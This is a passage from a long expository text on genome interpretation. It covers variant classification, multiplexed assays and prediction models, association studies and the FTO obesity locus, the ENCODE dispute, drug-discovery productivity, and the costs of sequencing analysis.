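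Deciding which variant explains a patient's disease is hard mainly because most harmful variants are very rare. The ACMG statement *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of the variants in ClinVar were each submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most of them have turned up in only one person. A specialist can't compare the patient with others who carry the variant when there are none on record. More sequencing finds some of those carriers, but it also finds variants that nobody has seen before.

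When specialists reclassify an uncertain variant, they move it towards benign 75% to 95% of the time. Most follow-up therefore doesn't produce a diagnosis, but it can spare a family years of worry or an unnecessary operation. About a third of reports from multi-gene tests now include an uncertain variant. Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting these variants to patients whose symptoms fit the gene, but generally not to healthy people in screening programmes. They also support splitting the uncertain class into low, middle and high, so that doctors can spend their time on the variants closest to "likely pathogenic". ACMG has yet to publish the revised classification rules that will set the boundaries.

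Outright reversals are rare. Sherloc, a points-based system for classifying variants, has gone through many revisions since 2015. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* reports 13 reversals among 2,909 classifications in an early version and 7 among 61,587 in a recent one. A low rate partly reflects caution, since a laboratory that leaves doubtful variants uncertain has little to reverse, but the share of variants Sherloc classified as uncertain fell over the same period.

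Laboratories re-analyse old cases because classifications change. A laboratory that reopens an unsolved case from March 2024 can compare the genome with the 1.2 million variants that ClinVar gained in the next 21 months and with any genes that researchers have linked to disease since. In 40 well-studied genes, Tejura and colleagues moved 6% of uncertain variants to a harmful class and 69% to a harmless one. If patients' reports followed the same pattern, about 6% of uncertain findings would become probable causes. The true rate should be higher where the symptoms already fit the gene, and lower in less-studied genes.

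Patients also need to be told when a variant is reclassified. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) compared the health records of 5,158 patients at two American medical centres with ClinVar. At least 1.6% of the classifications in the records were out of date. In 26 cases, a laboratory had changed its classification but the patient was never told.

### Testing thousands of variants at once

One way to produce missing evidence is to make every possible variant of a gene and test them together. Biologists call this a multiplexed assay, and sequencing is what makes it affordable. One method, VAMP-seq, measures whether a variant leaves the cell with enough of the protein:

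1. Researchers make copies of the gene with every possible change of one amino acid, and attach a fluorescent tag to the protein.
2. They put one version into each cell. If the change makes the protein unstable, the cell breaks it down and glows only faintly.
3. A machine sorts the cells into groups by brightness.
4. The researchers sequence the DNA of each group and count how often each version appears in it.

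Another method, saturation genome editing, changes the cell's own copy of the gene one letter at a time. It targets genes that cells need to survive and uses human cells with a single set of chromosomes, so there is no healthy second copy. Researchers sequence the cells at intervals, and the variants that disappear are the ones that broke the gene. Because the method edits the gene in its natural place, it also detects variants that disturb splicing.

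Researchers had already used assays of this kind on BRCA1, a gene whose harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Tejura and colleagues tested 62,215 variants in ten genes, including part of BRCA2, and added published results for 30 more genes. They converted each result into points based on how well the assay separated variants known to be harmful from those known to be harmless. Results near the boundary between the two got no points. Excluding these results raised agreement with known classifications from 93.6% to 97.9%, but it also raised the share of uncertain variants with inconclusive assay results from 6.8% to 20.3%.

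They combined these points with points from predictive models and used no other evidence about patients or families. This classified 12,135 of 16,115 uncertain variants (75%), 11,184 as benign or likely benign and 951 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. They also classified 62% of about 90,000 possible variants that no laboratory had yet reported. If a future patient has one of those they classified, the first report could include an answer.

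The method contradicted 0.66% of established ClinVar classifications (67 of 10,228). It moved another 30% back to uncertain, and the rate is 0.94% without them. In 62 of the 67 contradictions, the method called a harmful variant harmless, which is the more dangerous error because a patient might stop having regular cancer checks. Some of the ClinVar classifications may have relied on the same assays or models, so the agreement may be partly circular. When Tejura and colleagues removed that overlap, they had 194 variants left and the rate rose to 2.23%.

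Another problem is the threshold for "likely benign". The 2015 rules required at least two pieces of supporting evidence, but the points system requires only one point. About 5% of the method's verdicts of "harmless" rest on one weak result, and Tejura and colleagues estimate that evidence this weak would miss about 40% of harmful variants.

An assay also measures only the properties its designers chose. The same team measured protein quantity, location in the cell and binding to other proteins for variants in 30 genes. In 40% of the genes, only one of the three tests detected harmful variants, and in a third of the genes, none did. A normal result can therefore mean either that the protein works or that the assay measured the wrong property.

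Sorting variants into working and broken leaves out the ones in between. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* describes 70 BRCA2 variants that reduce the protein's function and raise cancer risk, but by less than a fully broken copy does. Laboratories had submitted 55 of them to ClinVar, and for 42 of these the submissions agreed on "uncertain". When the study applied the classification rules itself, 14 of the 70 came out as likely pathogenic and 18 as likely benign. More evidence won't make a moderate risk fit neatly into either class.

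The 40 genes are about 1% of those that matter in the clinic. Atlas of Variant Effects' *We're pleased to share our 2025 Annual Report!* (2026) reports more than 7 million measurements in over 700 genes, but some of those genes are from other species. Only some of the human results have had the calibration that doctors need before using them.

### Predicting the effect of a variant

A model that predicts harm from the sequence alone needs no experiments on cells and covers nearly every gene. Older programs mostly rely on comparing species. If a protein has the same amino acid at some position in fish, mice and people, changes there probably killed or weakened the animals that had them, so a new change at that position is suspect. Richards and colleagues put the accuracy of most such programs at 65% to 80% on known disease variants, and noted that they tended to label too many variants harmful.

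The 2015 rules therefore gave predictions little weight. Agreement among any number of programs counts as one piece of supporting evidence, because the programs use much the same information. Counting each program separately would repeat the mistake of variant callers that treated shared errors as independent. Predictions alone can't justify a classification under those rules, and ClinVar does not accept classifications based only on predictions, according to its *Submission instructions*.

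Newer models are more accurate. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, and two others called REVEL and MutPred2 each give a missense variant a score. Tejura and colleagues ran their method with each model in turn:

| Model | Uncertain variants resolved | Contradictions with ClinVar |
|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 75% | 0.66% |
| MutPred2 | 78% | 0.69% |
| AlphaMissense | 79% | 1.14% |

The differences between models are small, and the model that resolved the most variants also made the most errors. The assays contributed more to the reclassifications than the models did. In the run with REVEL, every variant that moved to a harmful class had assay evidence, and for 18% of them it was the only evidence. Predictions alone were enough to reclassify 8% of the variants that moved to a harmless class.

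The same score also means different things in different genes. REVEL gives high scores throughout MSH2, a gene linked to bowel cancer, so a threshold set on all genes together wrongly marks some harmless MSH2 variants as suspicious. Tejura and colleagues fixed this by setting thresholds for each gene, but only eight of the 40 genes they studied had enough known variants. Models are most useful for genes that nobody has studied, which are also the genes where they are hardest to check.

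Laboratories already depend on these tools, within limits. When the developers of Sherloc removed the AI-related criteria from 615,341 recent classifications, 21% of them changed. The AI evidence therefore often affects the final class, but this test can't show whether the resulting classifications are correct, because many of the variants have no established answer to check against.

### From a harmful variant to a diagnosis

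Richards and colleagues say laboratories must classify a variant on all the evidence, independently of the patient. Even a correct classification doesn't settle whether the variant explains the patient's disease. Wright and colleagues studied adult volunteers, who tend to be healthier than average, and found that about one in nine carried a rare variant that ClinVar lists as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, in a gene where one damaged copy can cause disease. Some carriers had an undiagnosed or mild condition, and some of the classifications may be wrong, but many people with a truly harmful variant never fall ill.

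If patients carry such variants at the same rate, about 100 of every 900 children a laboratory sequences will have one by coincidence. To rule out coincidence, someone has to compare the known effects of the gene with the child's symptoms, which may be incomplete, still developing, or badly described in the notes.

Doctors also differ over what to do with a result. Dewey and colleagues gave the twelve participants' reports to three primary-care doctors and two geneticists, and asked each to propose follow-up. The five agreed much less on which findings deserved follow-up (kappa 0.24) than the laboratory team had agreed on the variants themselves.

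Davies describes a contest in which 30 teams interpreted the genomes of three patients at Boston Children's Hospital. One patient, Adam Foye, had a muscle disease whose cause his family had been seeking for eleven years. It turned out to be in the gene for titin, the largest in the human genome. Because the gene is so long, healthy people also carry rare variants in it, so finding one is weak evidence until someone connects it with the patient's muscle disease.

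## From a statistical association to a biological mechanism

A doctor looking for a diagnosis asks which variant made one patient ill. Researchers who study common conditions, such as depression, obesity or type 2 diabetes, compare thousands of people to find the variants that are more frequent in those who have the condition. Usually many variants each shift the risk slightly, and researchers can detect such small effects only in a large group. These studies produce associations, which are statistical links between a variant and a trait. Biologists and drug companies also want to know the mechanism, meaning which variant changes which gene, in which cells, and how that leads to the disease.

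### Candidate genes

Until the mid-2000s, testing variants was so expensive that most researchers tested only a few. They picked a candidate gene, one whose known biology suggested a role in the disease, and compared how common its variants were in patients and in healthy people. In depression research, they often chose the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block.

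According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression by 2013, and few groups agreed. One pooled analysis of a serotonin transporter variant combined 39 studies with 6,836 patients and 14,903 healthy people, an average of about 560 people per study. Its results suggested that the variant raised the odds of depression by 9%. The review estimates that a study needs a sample of 9,575 for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, which is about 17 times the size of the average study.

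Small studies miss most real effects, and much of what they do find is false. The share of positive results that are real is

πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of tested variants that truly affect the disease, P is the chance of detecting a real effect, and α is the significance threshold, the chance that a variant with no effect passes the test anyway. Suppose that 1% of the tested variants matter, a study has a 10% chance of detecting each one, and the threshold is the usual 5%. Then only about 2% of the positive results are real.

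Small studies also exaggerate effects, because only a large apparent effect can pass the threshold, so the published effects look large even if the true ones are tiny or zero. Researchers could make this worse by trying several definitions of depression, or by testing whether a gene mattered only in people with a certain experience. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* describes such flexible analysis as common in studies of genes and environments.

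In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 genes most often studied for depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They registered their analyses in advance, used several definitions of depression, and checked whether childhood abuse or poverty changed a gene's effect. They found no clear evidence for any of the genes' best-known variants. As a group, the genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes were. Errors in diagnosing depression were unlikely to explain the result.

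In University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), senior author Matthew Keller stressed that depression is heritable but that very many variants contribute, each with a minuscule effect. The candidate-gene researchers were right that genes matter, but they picked the wrong ones, and their samples were too small to reveal the mistake.

### Why genome-wide studies replicate

A genome-wide association study tests variants across the whole genome without choosing candidates in advance. These studies became affordable partly because geneticists avoided sequencing whole genomes. The International HapMap Project sampled more than 250 people to find common variants, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate that sequencing their whole genomes might have cost $2.5 billion at the time. Instead, the project sequenced selected portions, then tested the variants it found in more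 people. Manufacturers used the results to design chips, which now test nearly two million variants for about $50 a person.

Testing a million independent variants at a 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false findings. Geneticists therefore divide the 5% by a million, which gives a threshold of 5 in 100 million. The table compares the two approaches using invented numbers:

| | Candidate genes | Genome-wide study |
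|---|---|---|
| Variants tested | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Variants with a real effect | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of detecting each | 10% | 10% |
| Threshold | 5% | 0.000005% |
| Real findings | 1 | 100 |
| False findings | About 50 | 0.05 |

The genome-wide study produces almost no false findings, even though it starts with worse odds because only one variant in a thousand matters. Its strict threshold requires only about five times as many people as the 5% threshold for the same 80% chance of detection. Detecting the serotonin transporter effect would take roughly 48,000 people, a number that national research collections can supply but a single clinic could not.

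A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If the patients in a study have different ancestry from the healthy people, variants that are more common in one population than the other will look linked to the disease, and adding people makes these false associations more statistically significant. Geneticists estimate each person's ancestry from thousands of other variants and adjust for it.

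With those precautions, researchers have kept finding more associations as they collect more data. In 2015 *Biological data sciences in genome research* estimated that several thousand variants are related to height, of which researchers had identified only a few hundred candidates. By 2022 Yengo and colleagues had studied 5.4 million people and found about 12,000, close to all the common variants that matter for height in people of European ancestry. For depression, genome-wide studies have found dozens to hundreds of associated regions.

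### Why an association names a region

Parents pass on their chromosomes in long pieces, so variants that lie close together tend to stay together for many generations. Geneticists measure how closely two variants travel together with r², which is 0 if knowing one tells nothing about the other and 1 if each always predicts the other. When one variant causes a trait, its neighbours become associated with the trait too:

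association score of a neighbour ≈ r² × association score of the cause

The score here is the chi-squared statistic, which grows in proportion to sample size. If the causal variant scores 100, a neighbour with an r² of 0.8 scores about 80. Random variation can hide that gap, but the gap widens as the sample grows, so more data can rule out the neighbour. If r² is 1, the two variants have identical scores in any sample from that population, however large.

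Nearby variants are often inherited together, so a genotyping chip can test one variant as a stand-in for many untested ones. But the variant with the strongest association may only be a neighbour of the one responsible. Studying people from other populations can help identify the responsible variant, because their ancestors' chromosomes may have broken at different points.

Even when researchers identify the correct variant, they often can't tell which gene it affects. Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, cite a finding that 93% of the top hits in genome-wide studies lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Many probably affect enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. Because DNA folds inside the cell, an enhancer can touch and control a gene a million letters away without affecting the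 nearest one.

### The FTO locus

A locus is a region of the genome that geneticists have linked to a trait, and the strongest one for obesity lies inside a gene called FTO. Müller, Tschöp and Hofmann (2013), in *Emerging Function of Fat Mass and Obesity-Associated Protein (Fto)*, trace the discovery to a 2007 study of type 2 diabetes, which other groups soon confirmed in populations around the world. The risk version has a very large effect for a common variant. People with two copies of it have 1.7 times the odds of obesity and carry about 3 kg more fat on average than people with none, according to Bjune, Laber and colleagues (2025), in *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells*.

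The locus contains 89 common variants that Europeans usually inherit together, spread over about 47,000 letters. None of them changes a protein.

Researchers started with FTO itself, and animal experiments seemed to support that choice. Mice without the gene were small and had less fat. *Hypothalamic-Specific Manipulation of Fto, the Ortholog of the Human Obesity Gene FTO* reports that changing the gene's activity in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls appetite, changed how much rats ate. But removing a gene can change an animal's weight even if the human variants don't affect that gene. Other groups proposed three other genes, acting in the brain, the pancreas or white blood cells.

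Claussnitzer and colleagues worked through the problem with cells from 100 healthy Europeans, of whom 52 had two copies of the risk version and 48 had none:

1. **Find the cell type.** They looked at maps of DNA activity in 127 types of cell and tissue. In the precursors of fat cells, the region contained an unusually long enhancer of 12,800 letters. They attached pieces of it to a gene whose product makes cells glow, and the risk version was 2.4 times as active as the other.
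2. **Find the gene.** Maps of how DNA folds suggested eight genes that the region could reach. Two of them, IRX3 and IRX5, were more active in precursor cells from people with the risk version. The difference didn't show up in whole fat tissue, where precursor cells are a minority.
3. **See what changes in the cell.** White fat cells store energy, and beige ones burn it to make heat. Fat cells from people with the risk version were larger and produced about a fifth as much heat.
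4. **Change the genes.** Turning IRX3 or IRX5 down in these people's cells raised heat production sevenfold. Turning either up in the other group's cells cut it eightfold. Mice with Irx3 blocked in their fat tissue stayed lean on a high-fat diet, although they ate and moved about as much as normal mice.
5. **Choose the variant.** The team compared the DNA around each variant across species, looking for patterns that evolution had preserved. The best candidate was rs1421085, where the risk version has a C instead of a T. In laboratory tests, a protein called ARID5B, which keeps the enhancer quiet, attached to the T version but not to the C version.
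6. **Edit that one letter.** In cells from a person without the risk version, changing the T to a C doubled the activity of IRX3 and IRX5, and changing it back reversed the effect. In cells from a person with the risk version, changing the C to a T raised heat production sevenfold.

The last step, editing, was the most important because more sequencing could not have replaced it. In several populations, rs1421085 has an r² of 1 with the variant that had the strongest reported association, so population data couldn't show which of the two mattered. Editing separated their effects by changing one letter and leaving the other 88 variants unchanged.

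Cheap sequencing helped a great deal with the earlier steps, since the maps of activity and folding come from sequencing-based experiments and were already public. But it took nineteen authors and their laboratories to grow and test the cells, breed the mice and edit the letter, and that work came eight years after the association was discovered.

### What researchers still dispute about FTO

The 2015 account leaves out the brain, although earlier human studies had pointed to it. In a count from 2010, nine of ten studies linked the risk versions to greater appetite or food intake, while the risk versions showed no link to burning less energy. *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (2021) reports that several variants on the risk version, not only rs1421085, change several enhancers that control IRX3 and IRX5 in both fat and brain. Marcelo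 Nóbrega, a geneticist at the University of Chicago who worked on the study, said of the rival camps that "everyone was right", in UChicago Medicine's *Expression of obesity-associated genes correlate with metabolic and behavioral changes*. Having several causes would explain the conflicting results, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes.

Tests in whole animals gave weaker results than tests in cells. In *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry*, Laber, Forcisi and colleagues (2021) deleted 82 letters of mouse DNA at the matching position. Males on a high-fat diet gained slightly less weight, but females and mice on a low-fat diet showed no difference. In males, Irx3 became less active in the precursors of fat under the skin, as expected, but more active in those of fat around the reproductive organs. Its activity in the hypothalamus didn't change. The experiment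 supports a role for this stretch of DNA, though a small one that depends on sex, diet and the type of fat. Mice may also be a poor model for a 3 kg difference in people.

Researchers also disagree about what IRX3 does. The 2015 team concluded that it suppresses heat production, and *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* reports lower heat production in human cells with the risk letter. But *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* argues the opposite, and *IRX3 Overexpression Enhances Ucp1 Expression In Vivo* found that extra IRX3 raised the activity of a key heat-producing gene in living animals. Bjune and colleagues report that removing IRX3 stops mouse embryo cells from becoming fat cells. The experiments differ in species, dose and timing. The risk letter raises IRX3 twofold, and only for a short time early in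 a cell's development, which could well have a different effect from a permanent large rise or a complete loss.

Even which gene is involved isn't entirely settled. *FTO in health and disease* still lists two hypotheses, regulation of FTO itself and regulation of neighbouring genes. The best-supported finding is that changing this one letter in human fat precursor cells changes heat production and the expression of IRX3 and IRX5. It is much less clear how much of the extra 3 kg this explains.

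### How many loci have a mechanism

Geneticists knew of more than 90 loci for obesity when Laber and Cox commented on the study in *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans* (2015). In 2025, Bjune and colleagues put the number for body-mass index at more than 1,100. Researchers found the new loci by adding people to association studies, but they can't find mechanisms that way, because each locus may involve a different gene and cell type.

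Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand report more than 70,000 variants with strong associations across all traits. In *The landscape of GWAS validation*, Alsheikh and colleagues (2022) searched the literature for variants outside protein-coding DNA whose effects researchers had confirmed by experiment. They found 309, covering 130 diseases and traits, which is about 0.4% of the associations. The share of causes explained is higher, because many of the 70,000 variants are neighbours marking the same cause, but it is still probably a few percent at most. Some of the 309 may also turn out to be as contested as FTO.

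Multiplexed assays have made part of this work faster. For DNA outside genes, researchers attach thousands of short pieces to a reporter gene and measure each one's activity. Predictive models can suggest which variants to test. *Regulatory risk loci link disrupted androgen response to pathophysiology* used one to identify 12 variants in the FTO region predicted to change enhancer activity in some of nine cell types. Earlier reporter experiments had confirmed three of them, including rs1421085. Newer models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome process a million letters of DNA at a time and predict effects on distant genes, as well as effects within genes, which matter for diagnosis.

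These tools are most useful for the first two FTO steps and part of the fifth, where the task is to shorten a list. They can't yet identify which change in which cell produces a disease. They are also hard to check, since nobody has a large truth set of causal variants like the one that allowed software to take over variant calling. The few hundred confirmed cases form a small set, which is biased because researchers chose to study loci with strong effects and convenient cells.

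### The ENCODE dispute

The activity maps behind the FTO work came from large public projects. One of them was ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), an NHGRI programme to catalogue the working parts of the human genome. In 2012 its consortium published results from 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types and announced that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. The project became known for this claim, which its data didn't support, and newspapers reported the end of "junk DNA".

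The 80% figure depended on a broad definition, which counted any stretch of DNA that took part in at least one biochemical event in at least one type of cell. DNA that cells copy into RNA contributed the most, covering 62% of the genome. Much of this DNA lies between the protein-coding parts of genes, and splicing removes the RNA copied from it. Sites where ENCODE found regulatory proteins attached to the DNA covered only about 8% of the genome.

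The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues replied in 2013 with *On the immortality of television sets*, arguing that a function is something natural selection has preserved because it helps the organism. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Likewise, a protein may attach to DNA by accident, since the short sequences it recognises occur by chance throughout a three-billion-letter genome.

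Graur and colleagues drew their main evidence from comparing species, the method behind the older programs for predicting harmful variants. Less than 10% of the human genome changes slowly enough to suggest that selection protects it. If 80% were functional, at least 70% of the genome would be functional DNA that no mutation could ever damage, which they considered absurd.

Selection leaves little trace in DNA that became useful recently or that affects health only after people have had children, and a variant can be medically important without having affected survival or reproduction. ENCODE's researchers made some of these points in 2014, in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, while accepting that biochemical activity alone doesn't establish function. Graur's side had the stronger argument about the 80%, because a test that most of the genome passes does little to separate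 the important parts from the rest.

The measurements were mostly sound, and other researchers built on them. Sixteen of the 127 cell types in the FTO study's maps came from ENCODE, and the study's senior author, Manolis Kellis, was also a leading author of the 2014 response. His team used activity only as a clue to where to look, then changed the DNA to find out whether it did anything. More data of the same kind couldn't have settled the dispute. Measuring more cell types would have raised the 80% figure, since each new type adds some activity that the others lack.

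### Genes of unknown function

Interpretation is incomplete even for genes, the part of the genome that biologists understand best. In 2016, Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes by removing groups of genes until the cell needed nearly all that remained to grow well. They had written the whole genome themselves, but they did not know what 149 of the genes (almost a third) did. Later work has suggested roles for some of them.

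*Hidden in plain sight* (Wood et al., 2019) estimated that about a fifth of human proteins had no known biological role. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of nearly all human proteins. A protein's shape often suggests what it might attach to, but not what the cell uses it for.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers choose their subjects. Edwards and colleagues estimated in 2011 that about 75% of protein research still concerned the 10% of proteins that biologists had known before the human genome was mapped. A scientist who works on a familiar protein has antibodies, mouse strains, earlier papers to build on and reviewers who understand why the work matters. After the genome was mapped, anyone could get the list of the other genes for free, but few researchers had a reason to work through it.

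### Whether cheap data produced more drugs

New medicines are one measure of final output that people outside biology care about. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

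Over the same decades, chemists became able to make hundreds of times more molecules a year, robots made testing them far cheaper, and sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell's team listed several reasons for the decline, including stricter regulators and the difficulty of improving on good drugs that were already cheap. They also suspected that the industry had overrated its ability to find drugs by testing huge numbers of molecules.

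Scannell and Bosley (2016) developed that suspicion in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. Companies choose molecules using models of disease, such as a protein in a dish or a sick mouse. The predictive validity of a model is the correlation, r, between how well molecules do in it and how well they do in patients. If a company tests N molecules and keeps the best, then under simple assumptions

expected quality of the chosen molecule = r × E(N)

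where E(N) is the average of the highest score among N random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. E(N) grows very slowly:

| Molecules tested | E(N) | Quality if r = 0.4 | Quality if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 4.39 | 1.76 | 2.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

A company that tests a million molecules in the worse model does about as well as one that tests 10,000 in the better model. This fits Scannell and Bosley's conclusion that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or hundredfold change in the number of tests. The industry may therefore have gained little from cheaper testing if its models were getting worse at the same time. The models may have worsened because companies stop working on a disease once a good model has led them to good drugs, which leaves the diseases with poor models. The theory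 is hard to test directly, since nobody measures the correlation for most models until many drugs have succeeded or failed.

Genetics offers a different kind of model, because the evidence comes from people. If a variant that weakens a gene also protects its carriers from a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein is more likely to work against that disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes with and without genetic evidence linking the target to the disease. Those with it were 2.6 times as likely to go from first human trials to approval. If one programme in ten succeeded without genetic support, about one in four would with it.

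Cheap genetic data seems to have raised output, but only where researchers could interpret it. Programmes succeeded more often when researchers were more confident about which gene was responsible. The size of the variant's effect made little difference, and later associations, which are mostly weaker and come from much larger samples, were about as useful as early ones. The comparison is observational, and companies may have run their genetically supported programmes better, although that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

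*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and then rose. Genetics and the industry's move towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often accept smaller trials, may each account for part of that. A company that wanted to use the FTO locus would still have to decide whether to block IRX3 or boost it, and whether to do so in fat or in the brain.

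## What analysis has cost in money and staff

In 2010 and 2011, several people who worked on sequencing projects estimated the cost of the work that follows sequencing. Their figures for one human genome ranged from about $2,300 to $1 million, partly because they meant different things by "analysis". Health economists have since added up what hospitals and laboratories spent on complete tests. Most totals were a few thousand dollars, and analysis usually made up less than half.

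### The warnings of 2010 and 2011

Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010) collected several forecasts. The cancer researcher John McPherson feared that each $1,000 genome would come with $20,000 of analysis unless laboratories got better tools. Bruce Korf, then president of the American College of Medical Genetics, spoke of a $1,000,000 interpretation. Chad Nusbaum of the Broad Institute, a large American sequencing centre, thought storage would be the limit, costing perhaps $2,500 for a genome that cost $100 to sequence. None of the three showed a calculation. Russ Altman, a bioengineer at Stanford, considered the computing trivial but expected interpretation to keep researchers busy for fifty years.

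The best-known figure is $100,000. The genome scientist Elaine Mardis used it in the title of a 2010 article, as a question, but didn't mention it in the text. She was worried about the number of people involved. At a conference on personal genomes she had just helped organise, speakers described patients whose diseases they had traced by sequencing. These cases had needed molecular and computational biologists, geneticists, pathologists, doctors who knew the disease, nurses, genetic counsellors and computing staff. She doubted that hospitals could assemble such a "dream team" for every patient. She didn't rule out sequencing in the clinic, but listed what had to improve first, including the reference genome, knowledge of what genes do, and software good enough for medical use. She also wanted training programmes, beginning with pathologists and genetic counsellors.

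*The real cost of sequencing* (Sboner, Mu and colleagues, 2011) gives a more detailed estimate. Sequencing a genome at 30x coverage would cost about $6,500, including $500 for preparing the library. Mapping the reads on rented computers, with a few days' storage, would cost about $40, and calling every kind of variant would cost less than $75. Sboner's team estimated that "downstream analyses" would cost more than $100,000 and take months. They expected sample collection and interpretation to account for a growing share of project costs by 2020, as sequencing's share shrank.

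The $100,000 figure was much less solid than the other entries, which came from price lists. The team gave the same figure for an experiment that measures gene activity and produces a tenth as much data, and they called the cost of staff "hardly quantifiable". If an analyst costs $60,000 a year, as another estimate from the time assumed, $100,000 pays for twenty months of one person's work. The paper's examples include comparing a genome with Neanderthal DNA and searching it for signs of natural selection. So the figure looks like the price of a research project, a much bigger job than answering one medical question.

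The $60,000 salary comes from David Dooling of the Genome Center at Washington University, who reached a much lower estimate in 2010. He worked out the full cost of what manufacturers called a $10,000 genome, using round numbers of about the right size. Samples, library preparation, wear on the machine, computing support, disks and 50% overheads brought the cost of producing the data to nearly $25,000. Analysis added about $2,300, roughly 10% of that, and disk space made up two-thirds of the analysis cost before overheads. Checking the variants and managing the project brought the total to about $30,000.

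Dooling's analysis stops at an annotated list of variants, and his budget includes no money for interpreting them. His 10% figure therefore doesn't contradict Sboner's team, whose figures for computing are even lower. Both costings show that the software steps are cheap, and the dispute is only about the cost of interpreting the results.

### What complete tests have cost

Economists usually work out what a genetic test costs by listing and pricing every chemical, hour of work and piece of equipment it uses, a method called micro-costing. Many micro-costing studies look at family tests, in which the laboratory sequences a child with a suspected rare disease and both parents, so the cost covers three genomes.

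*The complete costs of genome sequencing* (Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) covers a UK National Health Service laboratory that processed 399 samples a year. *Continuing the sequence* estimates the cost of family tests in Scotland. *Estimating the costs of genomic sequencing in cancer control* (Gordon, White and colleagues, 2020) uses data from 1,433 patients in six projects in Brisbane. *The cost of proband and trio exome and genome analysis* (Mordaunt, Santos Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), also an Australian study, covers five kinds of test for rare disease.

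*A Micro-costing and Cost Consequence Analysis from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Wu, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures. The trial randomly assigned 653 families at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto to whole-genome or exome tests. The newest costing, by Vu and colleagues, covers a programme in England that sequences healthy newborns. Omnicuris summarises it in its *genomic newborn screening costs analysis*.

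The table compares these costs with the early estimates. Few studies report analysis costs separately, so the last column gives the nearest available figure.

| Source | Place and date | What the figure covers | Cost | Share for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mardis (question) | US, 2010 | One genome and its interpretation | $1,000 + $100,000 | 99% |
| Dooling (estimate) | US, 2010 | One genome, from sample to checked variants | $30,000 | About 8% |
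| *The real cost of sequencing* (estimate) | US, 2011 | Research on one genome | $6,500 + over $100,000 | Over 90% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Australia, 2017–18 | Tumour and blood genomes, without research or staff training | AU$4,830 and AU$2,895 in two projects | 2% and 27% |
| *Continuing the sequence* | Scotland, 2018 prices | Three genomes, from recruitment to interpretation | £6,625 | 30% |
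| Schwarze and colleagues | UK, 2019 | Three genomes, including software analysis and report | £7,050 | At most 32% (everything except consumables) |
| Wu and colleagues | Canada, 2021–23 | Three genomes, with machines and overheads | CA$4,364 | 28% (software and all labour) |
| Mordaunt and colleagues | Australia, 2023 prices | Three genomes | AU$11,589 | 27–63% (all labour, across the five tests) |
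| Omnicuris, on Vu's study | England, 2026 | One newborn's genome, from recruitment to confirmatory tests | £1,208 | At most 42% (everything except sequencing) |

At SickKids, staff and software together cost CA$1,239 per family, or about US$950, roughly a hundredth of the figure in Mardis's title. An earlier SickKids study, which used older machines, put the cost of a family test at CA$6,556, about 50% more than the later study did. Between the two studies, the cost of chemicals and other supplies fell by about a third and the cost of software by half, which Wu's team attributed to more automation.

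Differences between countries and laboratories are as large as the changes over time. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, a review of seven micro-costing studies, found that a family genome test cost between £4,629 and £9,118 in 2024 pounds. The estimates varied with the country, the kind of patient and the number of samples a laboratory handled.

Some of the variation comes from the accounting. Gordon's team found that library preparation and sequencing made up 77% of the cost on average across their six projects, and data analysis only 9%, while Mordaunt's team found that labour could reach 63%. The figures differ partly because three of the Brisbane projects bought their sequencing from outside companies, so those companies' technicians' wages are counted in the price of sequencing. The Brisbane study also valued a laboratory scientist's hour at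 AU$47 to AU$52. Mordaunt (2024), in *Standardising Workforce Cost Estimates Across Australian Jurisdictions*, a preprint, later put it at AU$134 after adding leave, pension contributions and allowances. That choice alone would make the same hour of work look more than twice as expensive.

### Why the bills were smaller than the warnings

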